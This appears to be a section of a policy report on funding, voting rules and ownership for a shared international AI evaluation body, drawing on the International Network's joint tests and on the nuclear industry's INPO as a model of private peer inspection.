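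Multi-year pledges help the body plan, though many legislatures vote money one year at a time and can refuse to honour a minister's promise. The body should stagger the pledges' end dates. If eight governments made four-year pledges in the same year, all eight could leave together when the pledges expired. If two expired each year instead, the body would never have to renegotiate most of its income at once.

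Members will be tempted to spend a reserve whenever they want to avoid raising dues. The rules should therefore allow them to use it only when a funder leaves, and require them to refill it afterwards. An endowment, which pays for work from investment income and leaves the capital untouched, would give more lasting protection but cost far more. At a return of 4 per cent after inflation, replacing A's $10 million would take an endowment of $250 million, and covering the whole $40 million budget would take $1 billion. An endowment of $15 million would yield $600,000 a year, not quite enough for two staff.

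A cap on any one funder's share reduces that funder's leverage, but it can force a body to turn down money it needs. If other donors give $15 million, a 25 per cent cap allows the largest donor to give only $5 million. When a smaller donor leaves, the largest donor's permitted gift falls too. A new body could start with a high cap and lower it each year.

For earmarked gifts, Curl passes on three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. The body should require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any one donor's share of a programme, and decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. An AI body might accept money for testing biological risks in general but refuse money for testing only foreign developers' models. Each earmarked gift should also cover its share of administrative costs. WHO charges gifts this way and expected the charges to supply 14 per cent of its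 base funding in 2024–25, but this income falls when the gifts stop.

None of these measures secures model access, which still needs its own agreement with developers.

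## What makes participants treat the body as their own?

Participants seem to treat a shared body as their own when they control part of its work and would lose something by leaving. Paying dues may strengthen that attachment, but there is little evidence that dues create it. In joint AI testing, some governments have contributed expertise, but there is no record of them running the tests themselves. The clearest case among firms is the American nuclear industry, which has paid for its own inspectors since 1979. A regulator and an insurer help keep the companies compliant, but the public can't read the inspectors' findings.

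### Five signs of ownership

A government's actions are a better guide than its statements to whether it treats a shared body as its own, because a minister can praise the body and still cut its funding.

| Sign of ownership | What to look for | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| A say over what the body tests | The government proposed a test and the body ran it | A seat on an advisory committee |
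| Staff who run the tests | The government's experts can run and repeat a test | Their names on the report |
| Use of the results | A ministry changed a rule, purchase or warning because of a finding | A statement welcoming the finding |
| A budget line at home | The regular national budget includes the dues | A minister's one-time pledge |
| Willingness to pay when a sponsor stops | Payments continue or rise after the sponsor leaves | Payments while the sponsor still covers most of the cost |

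The last sign is the most convincing, but it comes too late to help with planning, so a new body should track the other four while it still has a sponsor. Each of these can mislead alone. For example, a country that owes $400 a year may keep paying only because the bill is too small for its finance ministry to notice.

### Does paying create ownership?

People who favour early dues argue that governments value what they pay for. A finance ministry that pays will ask what it is getting, and officials who defended the cost have a reason to use the results. Others argue that no government will keep paying for work it can't influence, so governments need control before they start paying dues.

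One well-known experiment gives little support to the idea that payment creates commitment. The economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied the price of mosquito nets at clinics in Kenya. Women who got a free net were about as likely to use it as those who paid, but even a small charge greatly reduced the number who took one. Families deciding whether to use a net are very different from governments deciding whether to use a test result, but the experiment shows that a charge can drive participants away without making the rest more committed.

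The institutions in earlier sections also fit the rival view somewhat better. SEMATECH's members had founded it and sat on its board, and they took over its costs when federal money ended. The United States left WHO and Intel left SEMATECH even though each was its body's largest contributor. None of this settles the question, because participants that already care about a body are also more willing to pay for it.

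It would be safer to give governments full votes from the first day and raise their payments gradually, starting at 20 per cent of the budget in the eight-year schedule. A government that has to wait for influence may lose interest before its largest payments are due.

### Who ran the Network's joint tests

Adan and colleagues studied control over AI evaluation with a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get those resources. Adequacy means the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the results. Independence means evaluators can choose, run, publish and repeat their tests without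 anyone else's approval.

The paper applies its framework to public documents on 12 African evaluation projects and on the International Network's three joint testing exercises. In the African projects, teams that designed an evaluation but relied on outside infrastructure were at most partly independent. Only two teams, one at Sunbird AI in Uganda and one at South African universities, controlled both the design and the infrastructure and had high independence. The paper acknowledges that this result is partly circular, because it defines independence to include being able to run and repeat tests.

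The joint exercises are more revealing because most participants were rich. The table counts the exercises in which each institute had a documented role, by type of role.

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
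| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada had no documented model runs. Canada translated and annotated material in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analyses for those languages. Canada is much wealthier than Kenya but had a similar role, so national income can't fully explain these differences.

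### What Kenya contributed

In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute annotated models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. By July 2025 it had a larger part, building ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and the tools to go with them. France's was the only other institute to contribute new tasks without leading the exercise. Both reports list Kenyan staff among their authors.

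But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but had no documented control over the scoring system. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's members have since agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

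The documents can't show why the institutes divided the work this way. Kenya or Canada may have chosen to specialise. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so "not documented" doesn't mean that an institute ran nothing. The records also don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone, or whether its government used the results. They provide useful evidence on the first two signs of ownership but almost none on the other three.

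Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one type of test, including its scoring, and get direct access to models and computing. They also recommend written terms that last several years, and the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. Direct access is easy to arrange for models already on the market. Giving ten institutes an unreleased model is riskier, because each one adds another place it could leak from. A shared body could instead let visiting staff from every member run unreleased models at its own secure site.

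### Unequal capacity to take part

Control over a test is of little use to a government that has nobody to run it. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 report by Dias from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many described a lack of computing power as a major obstacle to AI assurance, a broad term for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. Specialists are also scarce and often move abroad for better pay.

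The report puts initial public funding for AI safety and trust at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. It compares these with 2025 allocations of $36.5 million for Canada's institute, $51 million for the EU's, $65 million for Britain's and $82 million for the American one. The American figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly $10 million a year that other sources give, but even without it, the gap is large, since Canada had about five times as much as Brazil. Given Canada's budget, lack of money is unlikely to explain why its institute has no documented model runs.

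A shared body could provide computing for a few poorer members at little cost. The highest price Dias quotes for renting specialised chips from Google Cloud is $64,000 a month. That comes to $768,000 a year, just under 2 per cent of the $40 million example budget. Training people to use the chips would take longer than renting them. Tests also need more than translation. A standard test for bias leaves out caste, a common basis of discrimination in India, so Indian evaluators had to rewrite the test or build new ones.

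Excluded countries may also organise without the existing institutes. In February 2026, research and civil society groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in India. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called it "timely but also late" because the existing system had excluded so many countries. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an Indian university, noted that several such networks were starting at once and urged them to coordinate. Separate networks can study local problems better, but they would lose some of the savings from sharing an evaluator.

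### Votes for large and small payers

A voting rule has to give poor members real influence without driving large payers away. In the earlier example of eight governments, A pays 25 per cent of the dues and H pays 1 per cent. Suppose each government is equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the others do. For any one government, the other seven can then vote in 128 equally likely ways, and its vote is decisive in those where it would change the result.

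| Rule | What a proposal needs | A's vote is decisive | H's vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote | 5 of the 8 governments | 27% of cases | 27% of cases |
| Votes weighted by dues | Governments paying more than half the dues | 48% | 5% |
| Double majority | Both of the above | 32% | 23% |

With equal votes, D to H could outvote A, B and C while paying only 35 per cent of the dues. Weighted votes solve that problem but leave H with almost no influence. A double majority protects both sides fairly well, but it causes more deadlock because any four governments can block a proposal. Real governments vote in blocs, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

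CERN gives every member one vote, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and the smallest members pay well under 1 per cent. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but members try to get close to unanimity, which gives large payers more influence than their votes suggest. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay more than half the budget, and all four have been members since CERN began in 1954. But among smaller payers, Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and Austria announced in 2009 that it would leave, then changed its mind within weeks.

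CERN is encouraging evidence for equal votes, but its members cannot run the same experiments elsewhere. A rich government that lost a vote at an AI evaluation body could spend more on its own institute. The International Monetary Fund instead gives the United States about a sixth of the votes, which lets it block the most important decisions alone because they need 85 per cent. This veto gives the United States a reason to stay, but the same rule at an AI body would let the home country of most leading developers block changes it disliked.

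The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, requires a double majority when members can't reach consensus. A proposal needs support from 60 per cent of the participants and from members who provide 60 per cent of the contributions. If the same threshold applied to dues, A and B in the example could block a proposal together, but neither could block one alone.

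An evaluation body could reasonably use a double majority for its budget and equal votes for its yearly testing plan. It could also let each member choose one test a year. If the body ran 80 tests, the eight governments' choices would make up a tenth of them. Under any of these rules, no member should vote on the findings.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the strongest example of a shared evaluator that firms treat as their own. American power companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter federal rules.

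INPO had 22 members in January 2025, according to its own account in a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor had stayed a member throughout. The members' chief executives make up most of INPO's board. Because the industry oversees its own inspectors, a council of 10 to 15 outsiders also advises the board.

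The fullest independent description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered it as a model for the oil industry. Each company paid according to how many reactors it owned. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, two and a half times the example AI body's. If dues covered all of it, they averaged about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. INPO had about 400 staff, including some 60 on long-term loan from members, and matched the industry's salaries to attract experts.

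INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data and two weeks at the plant, then wrote its report. INPO also monitors plants between visits, using data on equipment, power output and unusual events, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

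Each site got a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent had the top grade, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the sites with the top grade.

If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the company's membership. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants temporarily or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

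### The pressure behind the peer review

INPO's best-known success depended on the federal regulator, the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors privately reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some operators slept on the job. More than two years of these warnings failed to fix the plant, and it kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The episode established INPO's reputation.

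Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own together, also puts pressure on them. It insures them against damage to their plants and the cost of lost power, sees INPO's ratings, and charges less for well-rated sites. By 2011 it expected any company that left INPO to show how it would get equivalent oversight, though none had ever left. The BP commission's account suggests that in practice the insurer would have moved quickly towards cancelling the company's cover.

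American nuclear plants became much safer over this period. Workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level, and emergency shutdowns became rarer. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every plant belonged to it and federal rules were changing too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether industry funding compromises it.

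These ties may be weaker for new companies. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, a start-up building small reactors, thought it was too early to commit before the federal oversight rules were clear. Start-ups without an operating plant have less to lose from an industry-wide shutdown, and they haven't yet seen INPO's work save them money.

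### Which of these supports exist for AI

| Support behind INPO | Position in AI |
|---|---|
| A regulator can shut any plant | The United States doesn't license frontier models |
| The industry's own insurer expects membership | No insurer is known to do this for the leading developers |
| One accident could stop the whole industry's growth | A disaster could bring strict rules for everyone, but a developer might also gain customers from a rival's failure |
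| Similar technology makes it easier for companies to inspect one another | Developers compete directly and guard their methods |

The oil industry is closer to AI than the nuclear industry is in some of these respects. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the BP commission that oil companies kept moving to new places and technologies, while nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs. Oil companies also worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors and breaking antitrust law. AI developers would have the same worries, and their products change even faster.

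The commission also warned about industry bodies that do more than one job. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", and federal regulators had copied many of them. INPO, by contrast, does not campaign for nuclear power. The commission advised the oil companies to keep their new safety body outside the institute, but in 2011 they set it up inside.

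The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning could copy INPO's visits, loaned staff and private grades, but a developer that ignored it would have no licence or insurance cover to lose.

### What the secrecy costs the public

INPO argues that people speak frankly to inspectors only if their answers stay private, and that companies facing public criticism would aim to meet the legal minimum instead of trying to improve. This is a serious argument, because an engineer who admits to a mistake can help other plants avoid it, but may keep quiet if the admission could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

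GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) shows one drawback of an industry body that warns its members privately. The regulator was publishing about 90 safety notices a year. Over two years, it decided not to publish about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry. One of these concerned badly set relief valves at three plants. The companies knew about the problem, but the public didn't learn that the regulator considered it a possible danger at other plants. Some of the facts were in the plants' own reports, but people had to know where to look. GAO recommended publishing such notices even when INPO had already sent a warning.

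Private inspections can also replace public ones. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from 10 a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work, although GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended plans for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, according to Camacho. Nieh also called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the cuts go ahead, the public will depend more on INPO's findings, which it can't read.

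INPO's secrecy has one important exception. If it finds that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported the violation, it must make sure the regulator hears about it. The regulator's inspectors at each plant could also read INPO's reports, though in 1991 they were not allowed to keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

Secrecy would do more harm in AI than in nuclear power. Most people can't choose which plant supplies their electricity, but hospitals, schools and businesses can choose between AI models and would choose differently if they knew one had a serious flaw. AI also has fewer public inspectors to catch what a private body misses.

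### Durable and captured at once

A body that firms own can last for decades partly because it never does anything they would not tolerate. The chief executives on INPO's board can replace its head, and INPO keeps its grades private, which spares them public embarrassment. These arrangements help keep companies in, but they would also make it hard for an outsider to notice if the grades became too generous. INPO's long life is therefore good evidence that firms will pay for a shared evaluator, but it does little to show that the evaluator is strict.

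Nuclear companies have a strong interest in finding faults, since an accident could destroy their plant and turn the public against every other plant. AI developers would suffer from a disaster too, but some of the harm their models could do, such as helping strangers commit fraud, falls mostly on other people. Developers also gain more from releasing a model quickly. An evaluator they owned would probably help prevent accidents that hurt developers, but be less reliable on harms that mostly hurt others.

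One way to test such a body for capture is to ask when it last made a decision that hurt a powerful member. INPO can cite Peach Bottom and the plants it persuaded companies to close temporarily, though its best evidence is several decades old. An AI body could make the test easier by publishing how many models it failed, how many releases those failures delayed, and how often its board overruled its staff.

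Developers could also own a body for private peer review, while governments own a separate one that tests models and publishes the results. Staff at competing laboratories could then discuss mistakes in confidence, as nuclear engineers do, without controlling what the public learns about their products. The government body would need the right to see the private reviews and a rule against dropping its own tests because developers had already run similar ones.
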